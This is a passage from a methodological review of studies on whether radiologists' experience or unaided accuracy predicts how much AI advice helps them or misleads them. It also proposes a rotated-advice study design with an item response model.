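Oldham suggested comparing each person's change with the average of the two scores instead of with the first score, which needs no estimate of reliability. The covariance between *A* − *B* and (*A* + *B*)/2 is half the difference between the variances of *A* and *B*, so luck cancels out if it varies equally in both scores. As *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out, the correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores are equally spread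 out, so Oldham's method in effect tests whether AI makes readers' scores more or less alike.

The spread can change for other reasons. If radiologists' responses to AI vary widely but are unrelated to skill, scores will be more spread out with AI, and Oldham's method will then suggest that stronger readers gain more. Chiolero and colleagues also object that the method estimates the link between change and the midpoint of the two scores, which isn't what researchers usually want to know.

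Percentage scores cause a further problem because luck affects them less near 100%. Suppose AI raises every reader's true accuracy by exactly 15 points, from an average of 75% to 90%. On 30 cases, the standard deviation due to luck falls from 7.9 points to 5.5. Scores with AI are therefore less spread out, so Oldham's method gives a correlation of about −0.24. This would be read as weaker readers gaining more, although every reader gained the same amount.

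Selecting participants by score causes even more serious errors. Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, simulated weight-loss programmes that admitted only people with a body mass index of at least 30. When the programme's effect did not depend on starting weight, Oldham's method still showed a dependence in over 90% of the simulations. The same could happen if a hospital tested an AI tool only on radiologists who had done badly on an unaided test.

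Beggs and colleagues reduced the false findings to about 5% by adding a control group, although they could not recover the correct size of a real effect. In a reader study, a randomly assigned control group would read both sets of cases without AI. With 30 baseline cases, a useless AI would produce an expected slope of −0.68 in both groups. If readers truly gained half a point more for each point lower their baseline accuracy was, the slopes would be −0.84 with AI and −0.68 without it. The difference of −0.16 excludes the false slope, and dividing it by the reliability corrects for attenuation.

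A control group would also show how much of the difference between matched juniors and seniors arises without AI. If juniors and seniors all score 77% on the first set, the seniors will outscore the juniors by about 10 points on the next set even if nobody uses AI. A gap in the AI group would suggest that the tool affected them differently only if it were larger or smaller than 10 points, and the cause could still be the seniors' greater skill.

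## What do analyses based on each reader's own accuracy find?

Researchers who have each reader's unaided answers can test whether accuracy, and not just title or years in practice, predicts how software changes that reader's performance. Three such analyses of radiology data suggest that less accurate readers gain slightly more from the software on average, but the analyses offer little evidence about which readers are more easily misled when the software is wrong.

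### Mammograms and the six best readers

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment by Taylor and colleagues on computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. In the experiment, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each assessed the same 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order. Taylor and colleagues found that the software had no significant effect on average, and found no evidence that it affected more and less able readers differently.

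Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that opposite effects had cancelled each other out. They scored each reader's unaided ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They also scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software.

They then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the unaided readings and one to the aided readings. Each estimates the chance that a reader of a given ability detects a cancer of a given difficulty, and the difference between the two chances is the estimated effect of the software. The researchers selected the terms in each equation from the data, using a stepwise procedure. They added and removed terms, including squares, cubes and products of ability and difficulty, until no change improved the fit by more than a penalty for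 complexity.

On a plot of these differences, the software seemed to help most readers with easier cancers and to hinder the best readers with harder ones. The researchers divided the plot at an ability of 0.65 and a difficulty of 0.5, and compared the raw results on either side.

| Readers and cancers | Sensitivity without software | Change with software (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
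| 6 most discriminating readers, 15 difficult cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

This would mean that the most skilled readers were the most vulnerable, the reverse of the usual claim about experience. A plausible explanation is that the software marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, and a reader who sees no mark may take that as reassurance. In two earlier studies by the same group, which included many cancers the software had failed to mark, radiologists were significantly less sensitive with the software than without it.

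But the result for the six best readers is fragile. Without the software, they made 89 recorded decisions about difficult cancers and got 36 right. A fall of 14.5 percentage points amounts to about 13 of those decisions, spread over six people and 15 cancers.

The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the software appeared to do harm. Povyakalo and colleagues call the line at 0.65 "ad hoc" and describe their analysis as exploratory. A line at 0.60 would have put 16 readers in the top group, and one at 0.70 would have put two there, but the paper doesn't report how either would change the result. The confidence intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if the groups had been fixed in advance. The raw comparison isn't an independent check, because it uses the same readings as the plot.

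Another problem is that the analysis used the same unaided readings to identify the best readers and to set the baseline for measuring their loss. Some of the six probably reached the top group partly through lucky detections, which they would be unlikely to repeat with or without software. Each detected cancer adds twice as much to the ability score as each healthy woman correctly cleared, because there were half as many cancers as healthy women.

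By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could explain about 10 points of the six readers' 14.5-point drop. All 50 readers together detected 30.6% of the difficult cancers without the software. If the six were really no better than the others at these cancers, we would expect them to fall from 40.4% to about 30.6% on a second reading, even with the software switched off. Chance could easily explain the rest of the drop. If the six really were better at difficult cancers, regression to the mean would explain less.

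Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that regression to the mean had much influence, because ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity across the 50 readers (p = 0.08). This reply is weak, because a p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that there is no correlation, and the test covered sensitivity to all 60 cancers, including 18 so easy that nobody missed them. The concern is luck on the 15 difficult cancers, where the six readers had outscored the others by 11 points.

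The statistical model's estimates are also a reason for doubt. The largest estimated harm is on cancers that the software marked correctly, where the best reader's chance of detection falls from 71% to 28%. On unmarked cancers, the largest estimated fall is 16 points. If missing marks misled the best readers, the harm should be greater on unmarked cancers, and it is hard to see how a correct mark could do so much damage. Only one reader had an ability score that high, so the estimate may reflect chance in that person's results. When the researchers compared raw results separately for marked and unmarked cancers, they found no significant effect in either group.

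This objection applies less to the small benefit to the other 44 readers. They make up most of the sample, so their average is already close to the overall average and has little room to regress towards it. On the easier cancers, regression could explain at most 0.3 of their 1.6-point gain. The full gain is less than one extra cancer out of 45 per reader.

### Chest X-rays and 140 radiologists

Yu and colleagues had more readers and measured baseline and gain on separate cases. Their data came from an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, now available to researchers as the Collab-CXR dataset. Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. When the radiologists had AI, they also saw its probability for each finding, but no marks on the image.

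Of these radiologists, the 107 who never saw a case twice came from companies that read images remotely. The other 33, who worked for a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart, and saw each case with and without AI and with and without the patient's history. The reference probability for each finding was the average of five chest specialists' estimates.

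Gain here is the reduction, with AI, in the average distance between a radiologist's probabilities and the reference probabilities. After shrinkage, individual gains ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with unaided errors of 6.1 to 14.2 points. AI therefore helped some radiologists and harmed others. Yu and colleagues split the radiologists at the median gain, and the gains of the two halves differed by 0.83 points. Using any other predictor to divide the radiologists into equal halves could not produce a much larger difference.

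A model based on years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools divided the radiologists into those predicted to gain more and those predicted to gain less. The group predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and the other group gained 0.09.

The published intervals for the two groups imply that the true difference between them probably lies between −0.47 and 0.43 points, if the errors in the two averages are independent. This range rules out a predictor that sorts radiologists almost perfectly, but not one that captures half of the 0.83-point difference, which would still be useful to a hospital.

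Two features of the analysis make an effect of experience harder to detect. First, it divided radiologists at six years of experience, so it treated those in their first year the same as those in their sixth. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nearly all the apparent protection came from a group with about a decade more practice than the others. Second, several of the 15 findings were so rare that almost everyone correctly gave them a low probability, which left little error for AI to reduce.

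### Does unaided error predict gain?

Yu and colleagues next tested whether a radiologist's unaided error predicted the gain. They measured error and gain on separate cases, then repeated the analysis using the same cases for both to show the problem with doing so. The table gives the average gain for radiologists in each of five bands of unaided error.

| Unaided error | Gain, separate cases (95% interval) | Gain, same cases (95% interval) |
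|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.25 (−0.70 to 0.21) | −1.15 (−1.47 to −0.84) |
| Second | −0.21 (−0.43 to 0.02) | 0.08 (−0.17 to 0.31) |
| Middle | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.88) | 0.66 (0.33 to 0.97) |
| Fourth | 0.30 (−0.49 to 1.09) | 0.98 (0.27 to 1.77) |
| Highest | −0.42 (−2.18 to 1.13) | 0.41 (−0.98 to 1.92) |

When researchers measured radiologists' unaided error and their gain from AI on the same cases, AI seemed to harm the best radiologists and help the weaker ones. The slope was 0.357 after correction for attenuation (p < 0.001), so a radiologist with one more point of unaided error appeared to gain about a third of a point more from AI. The slope is positive because the researchers measured error, not accuracy. When they used separate cases, the harm to the best radiologists mostly disappeared, and the slope was still positive but no longer significant.

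However, luck probably doesn't explain all of the naive slope. The slope was 0.309 before correction for attenuation and 0.357 after, which implies that unaided error had a reliability of 0.309/0.357, or about 0.87. If skill had no effect on gain, a reliability of 0.87 would produce a false slope of only about 0.13. For luck alone to produce a slope of 0.309, the reliability would have to be 0.69.

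These figures are consistent with a real slope of about 0.2, if chance variation in the aided and unaided readings is independent. A radiologist at the 75th percentile of unaided error would then gain about 0.4 points more than one at the 25th percentile, which is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the gains. The non-significant result therefore does not show that skill is irrelevant. The estimate for the weakest of the five bands is also too imprecise to show whether AI helped or harmed those radiologists.

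Before correction for multiple tests, unaided error was significantly related to gain for three individual findings: lesions (p = 0.003), any abnormality (p = 0.005) and partly collapsed lung tissue (p = 0.016). Yu and colleagues conclude that, after correction, unaided error was a poor predictor for individual findings too. But the Benjamini–Hochberg correction they name, at the 5% level they used, would normally keep the results for lesions and any abnormality. Their p-values are the two smallest of 15, and they fall below the thresholds of 0.05/15, or 0.0033, for the smallest and twice that, or 0.0067, for the second smallest.

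Unaided error was much better at predicting how well radiologists read with AI. Average error with AI rose from 8.0 points in the band with the lowest unaided error to 14.9 points in the band with the highest, even when the two were measured on separate cases. A hospital can therefore learn a lot from an unaided test about who will make the most mistakes while using the software, but little about whom the software will help.

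### Adding confidence to accuracy

Accurate readers who underestimate their accuracy may defer to AI too much, and poor readers who overestimate theirs may ignore useful advice. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Management Science*) tested whether people's knowledge of their own accuracy affects how much they gain from AI.

Their 732 online participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one. They used the remaining 80 photographs, which everyone judged alone, to score each participant's accuracy and calibration. Accuracy was the share of estimates on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was the negative of the gap between average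 confidence and accuracy, so a higher score is better. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 70% of the time has a calibration of −10 points.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Participants whose baseline accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 1.6 points less. When the model also included calibration, they gained 2.2 points less, and participants whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. The separate baseline photographs and the control group rule out regression to the mean as the explanation for the smaller gains among more accurate participants.

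Martin, who also worked on that experiment, looked for the same pattern among the radiologists in Collab-CXR. An early version of his paper, dated June 2026, covered 68 radiologists and two broad findings. It reported that less accurate radiologists gained more, but the association was not significant (p = 0.12). A later version covers 227 radiologists, including the 140, and all 15 findings. For each case, Martin calculated the radiologist's accuracy and calibration from her other unaided cases.

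| Model | Change in gain per standard deviation of accuracy | Change in gain per standard deviation of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 points (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 points (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.685 points (p = 0.005) | 0.493 points (p = 0.026) |
| Both, 140 radiologists | −0.431 points (p = 0.195) | 0.337 points (not significant) |

These effects are small. A slope of −0.339 means that a radiologist who is one standard deviation more accurate gains about one fewer correct judgement per 300.

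The association with accuracy is at least stable within this dataset. Martin reports 16 versions of the combined analysis, which vary the design, weights, reference standard and measure of calibration. More accurate radiologists gained less in all 16, and the interval excluded zero in 13. For calibration or its substitutes, the interval excluded zero in only seven. The versions share most of their data, so they do not confirm the result independently. Martin also did not preregister the analysis.

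### Why did the accuracy effect double?

Calibration alone does not appear to predict how much radiologists gain, but adding it to the model doubles the estimate for accuracy because accuracy is part of both predictors. For an overconfident radiologist, calibration equals accuracy minus confidence. If two overconfident radiologists have the same calibration and one is five points more accurate, she must also be five points more confident. The estimate of −0.685 therefore comes from comparing radiologists who differ in both accuracy and confidence, and confident people may gain less because they change fewer answers.

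One of the 16 versions helps separate accuracy from confidence. It replaces calibration with the signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, and gives slopes of −0.579 for accuracy and −0.343 for the gap. If accuracy and the gap vary by similar amounts, these are equivalent to slopes of about −0.24 for accuracy and −0.34 for confidence, each with the other held constant. Confidence would then matter at least as much as accuracy, although the interval for the gap includes zero.

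Measurement error could also exaggerate the pattern. A lucky answer raises measured accuracy and, for an overconfident reader, improves measured calibration. Caplin and colleagues acknowledge that error in one predictor can make the other appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

In an invented example, every radiologist is overconfident, accuracy and confidence vary equally, and their correlation is 0.5. Each extra point of true accuracy reduces the gain by half a point, and calibration has no effect. The table shows what a very large study would find if it measured confidence perfectly but accuracy with error.

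| Reliability of accuracy | Accuracy slope, accuracy only | Accuracy slope, both predictors | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.87 | −0.44 | −0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.38 | 0.12 |

Measurement error alone makes better calibration look useful, and it makes the effect of accuracy look stronger when calibration is added to the model. Martin reports the same pattern, but his estimate for accuracy doubled, which is a larger increase than the example produces even with a reliability of 0.60. The overlap between the two predictors therefore better explains most of the increase.

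Martin reports no correction for attenuation. Because he expressed the slope per standard deviation of the measured score, correcting the accuracy-only model would enlarge the estimate by about 7% if reliability were 0.87 and 29% if it were 0.60. In the combined model, the direction of the bias is harder to predict because the two predictors share errors.

Caplin and colleagues did correct for measurement error, by repeatedly splitting the 80 unaided photographs into two sets and using the scores from one set to correct those from the other. The estimate for accuracy changed from −2.2 to −4.8 points per standard deviation, and the estimate for calibration from 1.4 to 1.8. Both remained significant and grew in magnitude, so measurement error had hidden part of the relationship in that experiment.

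### Do the analyses disagree?

| Analysis | Readers | Measure of gain | Separate cases for baseline and gain? | Main result for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Povyakalo and colleagues | 50 mammogram readers | Change in sensitivity | No | Best six lost 14.5 points on difficult cancers |
| Yu and colleagues | 140 radiologists | Fall in distance from the reference probability | Yes | Weaker readers gained more, not significant |
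| Martin | 227 radiologists | Change in share of correct judgements | Yes | −0.34 points per standard deviation, or −0.69 with calibration |
| Caplin and colleagues | 732 members of the public | Change in share of correct judgements | Yes, with a control group | −1.6 points per standard deviation, or −2.2 with calibration |

Yu and colleagues conclude that skill is a poor predictor of gain, while Martin concludes that lower accuracy predicts a larger gain. Despite these different conclusions, both found that weaker radiologists gained more, and neither result was significant at the 5% level without calibration in the model.

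The larger sample accounts for part of the difference. Among the 140 radiologists, Martin's combined model gives an estimate of −0.431, with an interval from −1.083 to 0.221. Among all 227, it gives −0.685, with an interval from −1.168 to −0.202. The smaller sample's estimate is less precise but consistent with the larger sample's.

The scores also measure different changes. Martin's measure changes only when an estimate crosses 50%, while the distance measure improves whenever an estimate moves closer to the reference probability, so skill could predict improvement on one better than on the other.

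The larger effects among members of the public may reflect how good their AI was, since a weak reader has more to gain from an AI that is much better than she is. Their AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone, whereas Caplin and colleagues report that the chest X-ray AI outperformed about 75% of radiologists.

The mammography result is the hardest to compare with the others because it concerns only cancers and the software marked places on the image without giving a probability. Its most striking estimate also depends on reusing the baseline readings, which exaggerated the slope in the chest X-ray data.

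### Who loses most when the AI is wrong?

Average gain is a poor measure of deference to wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. Juniors gain 6 points when it is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, so their average gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30, or 2.4 points. Seniors gain 3 points when it is right and lose 6 when it is wrong, for an average of 2.1. A study of average gain would find almost no difference between the groups, although juniors lose five times as much when the advice is wrong.

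The chest X-ray results from Yu and colleagues don't refute the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which compared experience groups when the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Most of the AI's probabilities in the chest X-ray data were within 20 points of the reference, so the average gain mostly reflects how radiologists responded to good advice. Yu and colleagues nevertheless present their findings as a challenge to earlier work on experience, including this experiment.

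Large errors by the AI did make radiologists' estimates worse. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, their estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. They worsened by 3.6 points when the AI was 40 to 60 points off, and by 16.8 when it was more than 80 points off. All the errors of more than 80 points were overestimates, similar to false alarms. Among smaller errors, radiologists improved by 2.7 points when the AI was 20 to 40 points too low, but worsened by 2.9 when it was 20 to 40 points too high. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a mechanism, because the AI's errors depend on the kind of case as well as on its advice.

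They did not report whether large AI errors did more harm to inexperienced or less accurate radiologists. They could not have measured this precisely, because only 371 readings involved an error of more than 80 points, fewer than three per radiologist.

Caplin and colleagues came closer to testing it, though only with members of the public. They divided the photographs by whether the AI's estimate was on the correct side of 50%. The table shows accuracy, calculated from their model, on the photographs that the AI got wrong, for participants whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well.

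| Baseline accuracy | Correct alone | Correct with wrong AI | Fall in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 49.9% | 34.1% | 15.8 | 32% |
| Average | 53.1% | 35.7% | 17.4 | 33% |
| One standard deviation above average | 56.4% | 37.3% | 19.1 | 34% |

Higher accuracy did not visibly protect participants from wrong advice. Everyone lost about a third of their accuracy, and more accurate participants lost slightly more points, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. The difference in points was not significant, with an interval from 4.2 points more harm to 0.9 points less for each additional standard deviation of accuracy. Attenuation may also make the relationship look weaker than it is.

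The pattern for confidence was different. Participants who were more confident relative to their accuracy gained significantly less when the AI was right (2.5 points less per standard deviation). They also seemed to lose less when it was wrong (1.9 points less), though this could be chance. General indifference to advice would produce both results. Senior clinicians could show the same pattern if they are more confident than equally accurate juniors.

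These analyses measure overall changes in accuracy, not switching. The Collab-CXR data would allow a more direct test for the 35 radiologists in Martin's early sample who read each case first without AI and then with it in the same session. Researchers could calculate how often each radiologist gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice, and relate that rate to the radiologist's accuracy on other cases. With so few radiologists, the test would be likely to detect only a strong relationship.

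## How can a study separate experience from accuracy?

A study can separate experience from accuracy only if some of its junior readers are as accurate without AI as some of its senior readers. It must also measure each reader's unaided accuracy well, and the AI's wrong advice must not occur mainly on hard cases.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) met some of these conditions in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it, three of which included mistakes the AI had actually made. Clinicians were right about the conditions that the AI got wrong 62% of the time without AI, and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions.

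In Jabbour and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were about as accurate without AI as doctors were (66% against 62%), although they train for less time. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 18 points, compared with 10 for doctors. If that difference is real, lower skill does not explain it. But the difference of 8 points has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 22, even if we treat every decision as independent. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference because they had too few clinicians to compare subgroups. They also could not have adjusted for individual skill, because each clinician made on average fewer than two unaided decisions of the kind the AI got wrong.

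### Choosing the question and the readers

Researchers should first state whether they want to estimate the total effect of experience or the effect that remains at equal accuracy. For the total effect, they should not adjust for accuracy. The design below is for the remaining effect.

A study needs to include both accurate juniors and less accurate seniors. If every senior reads more accurately than every junior, a statistical model can compare the two groups at equal accuracy only by extrapolating to readers the study didn't observe. Both kinds of reader appear in the mammography scores from Gandomkar and colleagues. Researchers can look for accurate juniors among doctors who have just finished specialist training, and for less accurate seniors among those who rarely read the kind of image in the study.

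A short screening test also helps to find them, but because of regression to the mean, the baseline needs a fresh set of cases.

Juniors and seniors whose accuracy is unusual for their experience may also differ in other ways that affect how they treat advice. Researchers should therefore record caseload, specialist training, confidence and previous use of AI. These characteristics are often correlated. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used AI tools before were older than those who had not, and more of them were doctors.

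### Rotating the advice

In the first session, every reader judges the same 60 cases alone. In the second, every reader judges 100 new cases, which the researchers have divided at random into five sets of 20. The readers form five groups, each with the same mix of juniors and seniors.

| Readers | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D | Set E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Wrong | None | Correct | Correct | Correct |
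| Group 2 | Correct | Wrong | None | Correct | Correct |
| Group 3 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | None | Correct |
| Group 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | None |
| Group 5 | None | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

Each reader gets wrong advice on 20 cases, correct advice on 60 and none on 20, in shuffled order. A fifth of the readers get wrong advice on any given case, so hard cases are no more likely than easy ones to have wrong advice. The 20 cases without advice show whether readers have become tired or more practised since the first session. Half the cases in each set should show disease, so that the wrong advice includes both misses and false alarms.

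*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) used a similar rotation to test two AI systems that help interpret genetic results. Fifteen readers each judged nine cases, three alone and three with each system. Each of the 45 cases appeared once under every condition, with a different reader each time.

### The model

The model starts from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each reader *i* an ability *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and each case *j* a difficulty *d*<sub>*j*</sub>. The log-odds of a correct answer are

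*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *d*<sub>*j*</sub> without advice,

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *d*<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*<sub>*i*</sub> with correct advice, and

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *d*<sub>*j*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*</sub> with wrong advice.

Here *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much correct advice raises this reader's log-odds of getting a case right, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much wrong advice lowers them. A reader of average ability has *a* = 0. If a case has difficulty −1, her log-odds are 1, so she has a 73% chance of getting it right alone. If *c* is 1, correct advice raises this to 88%. If *w* is 1.5, wrong advice lowers it to 38%.

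The two shifts differ between readers:

*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub>*a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c*<sub>S</sub>*S*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*i*</sub>

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>A</sub>*a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S*<sub>*i*</sub> + *v*<sub>*i*</sub>

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a senior and 0 for a junior, though a study could use years of practice instead. *w*<sub>0</sub> is the typical harm to a junior of average ability, and *w*<sub>A</sub> is the change in harm for each extra unit of ability. *w*<sub>S</sub> is the difference in harm between a senior and a junior of the same ability. The terms in the first equation have the same meanings for correct advice.

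The last terms, *u*<sub>*i*</sub> and *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, represent differences between readers that ability and seniority don't explain. One junior may trust computers more than another who reads equally well. Without these terms, the model would count 20 answers from one trusting junior as 20 separate pieces of evidence about juniors.

The study aims to estimate the seniority coefficient *w*<sub>S</sub>. A value of −0.5 means that wrong advice lowers a senior's log-odds by half a unit less than it lowers an equally able junior's. Selection or differences in training could also produce this difference, so the value does not prove that practice caused it.

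### Why not enter the baseline score directly?

A junior and a senior reader with the same number of correct answers in the first session usually still differ in true accuracy. If a study used that count as its measure of ability, which would be simpler, the model's estimate of the effect of seniority would include part of the effect of this difference.

A joint model estimates ability, difficulty and the advice shifts together. It accounts for the range of abilities that could plausibly have produced a reader's score of, say, 45 out of 60. Estimating ability first and then entering the estimate as if it were exact would discard that uncertainty. The model must also let average ability differ between juniors and seniors. Otherwise it will pull both groups' estimates towards one common average and bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

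*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning logic puzzles, handles a related problem with a model that links each person's change in ability to their estimated initial ability. The result reflects the uncertainty about both.

One assumption of the joint model is that a case is equally hard for juniors and seniors of the same ability. This would fail if, say, some X-rays showed a disease that only older doctors had ever seen. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* fitted the simplest version of the model, ability minus difficulty, to readings of children's X-rays and found that fewer than 1% of the X-rays were unexpectedly hard for some subgroups. The reliability was 0.75.

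Readers also differ in their threshold for calling an image abnormal, so one measure of ability per reader may not be enough. If false alarms and misses give different results, the model should estimate each reader's ability to find disease separately from their ability to clear healthy patients.

The log-odds scale can also make accuracy appear to affect suggestibility. If all readers abandon the same share of correct answers after wrong advice, the log-odds fall further for more accurate readers, so *w*<sub>A</sub> would be positive even though everyone is equally suggestible. *w*<sub>S</sub> should still be zero, because it compares readers of equal ability. But the fall in log-odds follows a curve as accuracy rises, and a model that fits a straight line may attribute some of the misfit to seniority. Researchers should fit a curve instead, or directly model how often readers switch answers.

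### Models that infer switching

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, showed how to model people's switching to an AI's answer without asking them for a first answer. Sixty online participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". Each classified 64 photographs alone and 192 with an AI's suggestions on the screen.

The model estimates each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty, then uses them to calculate the chance *p* that the person would have been right alone. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements, their chance of being right is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* with correct advice and *p*(1 − *s*) with wrong advice. Since *p* is known approximately, researchers can estimate *s* from the answers.

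Tejeda and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which 75 people answered before seeing the advice, so every switch was visible. The patterns in the two experiments matched well, though not exactly. In both, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. To study experience, researchers would let *s* depend on ability and seniority, as *w* does above.

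Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026) later adapted this approach in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*. Sonar analysts with varied experience classified images as mines or harmless objects, with advice from two people and an AI. The abstract reports that simple models can predict the analysts' behaviour, but gives no result for experience.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used an item response model with two abilities per person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Their 667 participants solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. People with lower solo ability gained most from the AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that treating the two abilities as separate improved the model's predictions by about five standard errors. Skill at the task therefore didn't fully determine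 how well people used the AI, which is a good reason to include *u* and *v*.

It also reports that people who did better with AI on problems it could solve tended to do better on problems it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80). If people had differed mainly in how readily they copied the AI, the best on one kind of problem should have been the worst on the other. The participants worked with a chatbot, so this may not hold for radiologists who see a single suggestion. Researchers should estimate the correlation between *u* and *v* from the data.

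A simpler model of this kind is already common in medicine. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* fitted a logistic model with random effects for each doctor's skill and each case's difficulty. The model let accuracy vary with years of experience, but it assumed that the effect of advice was the same at every level of experience. Adding an interaction between experience and advice would bring it much closer to the model above.

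### Fixing the test in advance

Before collecting data, researchers should register one main outcome, such as *w*<sub>S</sub>, and their definition of seniority. Otherwise they could try years of experience, job titles and several cutoffs, and report whichever gives the clearest difference.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, shows the difficulty. Wrong recommendations reduced trust by 0.70 points more among clinicians with over ten years' experience (95% interval 0.41 to 1.00). But the researchers tested at least six interactions in the same model. Six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result even if none of the effects were real. The interval is far from zero, so chance of that kind is not the most likely explanation. Still, the researchers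 call the finding hypothesis-generating because they had few participants. The finding also concerns trust, which may not predict decisions.

The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that people form their own prediction and also look at the AI's before deciding. Researchers should therefore check that readers looked at the advice. Otherwise, a senior reader who never noticed the AI's box would seem to have considered its advice and rejected it.

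### Three possible results

The next table shows invented results for cases with a difficulty of −1. Stronger readers are half a unit above average ability, and weaker readers are half a unit below.

| | Right alone | Right with wrong advice, if only ability matters | If only seniority matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker juniors | 62% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Weaker seniors | 62% | 18% | 38% | 27% |
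| Stronger juniors | 82% | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Stronger seniors | 82% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| *w*<sub>A</sub> | | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| *w*<sub>S</sub> | | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first and last rows of percentages are the same in all three scenarios, so a study that compared only weaker juniors with stronger seniors would find 18% against 62% in each one. Identifying the true scenario requires data on stronger juniors and weaker seniors.

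If only ability matters, seniority doesn't help predict how a doctor will rely on AI once the hospital knows how accurately that doctor reads without it. Practice may still protect against over-reliance by making doctors better readers. The hospital should test its doctors and supervise the weaker readers, including senior ones.

If only seniority matters, stronger and weaker juniors both lose 44 points when the advice is wrong, so a test without AI will not identify the doctors whom wrong advice harms most. The hospital could then reasonably use job titles to decide who needs training in using AI. Researchers would next want to find out what seniors have that equally accurate juniors lack, such as confidence or experience with software that makes mistakes.

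If experience and baseline accuracy both matter, the hospital needs to know both. In the table, a more accurate junior reader is safer than a less accurate senior one, but that result depends on the sizes of the two effects and on how much the readers differ in accuracy.

These interpretations also depend on the shift for correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and a general tendency to accept advice. If *c*<sub>S</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub> are both negative, seniors probably just take less advice. If only *w*<sub>S</sub> is negative, they are better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Taking less advice isn't necessarily wise, because in the paper's calculations, when the AI was more accurate than the person, a tendency to accept advice became more useful as the person got better at telling good advice from bad.

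### How many readers and cases?

A rough formula shows what determines the number of readers. Let *D* be the difference between equally accurate juniors and seniors that the study should detect, and σ the standard deviation of scores under wrong advice among such readers. Let *G* be the gap in average true accuracy between the two groups, σ<sub>T</sub> the standard deviation of true accuracy within each group, and λ the reliability of the baseline within each group. With equal numbers of juniors and seniors, the total needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is about

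(5.6σ / *D*)² × [1 + *G*² / (4σ<sub>T</sub>²λ)].

The first part is the number needed for a plain comparison, and the second reflects how much holding accuracy constant raises that number. The table uses a difference of 10 points, a σ of 15 points and a σ<sub>T</sub> of 5 points. The σ of 15 combines about 11 points from luck on 20 cases with wrong advice and 10 points from real differences between readers (their squares add).

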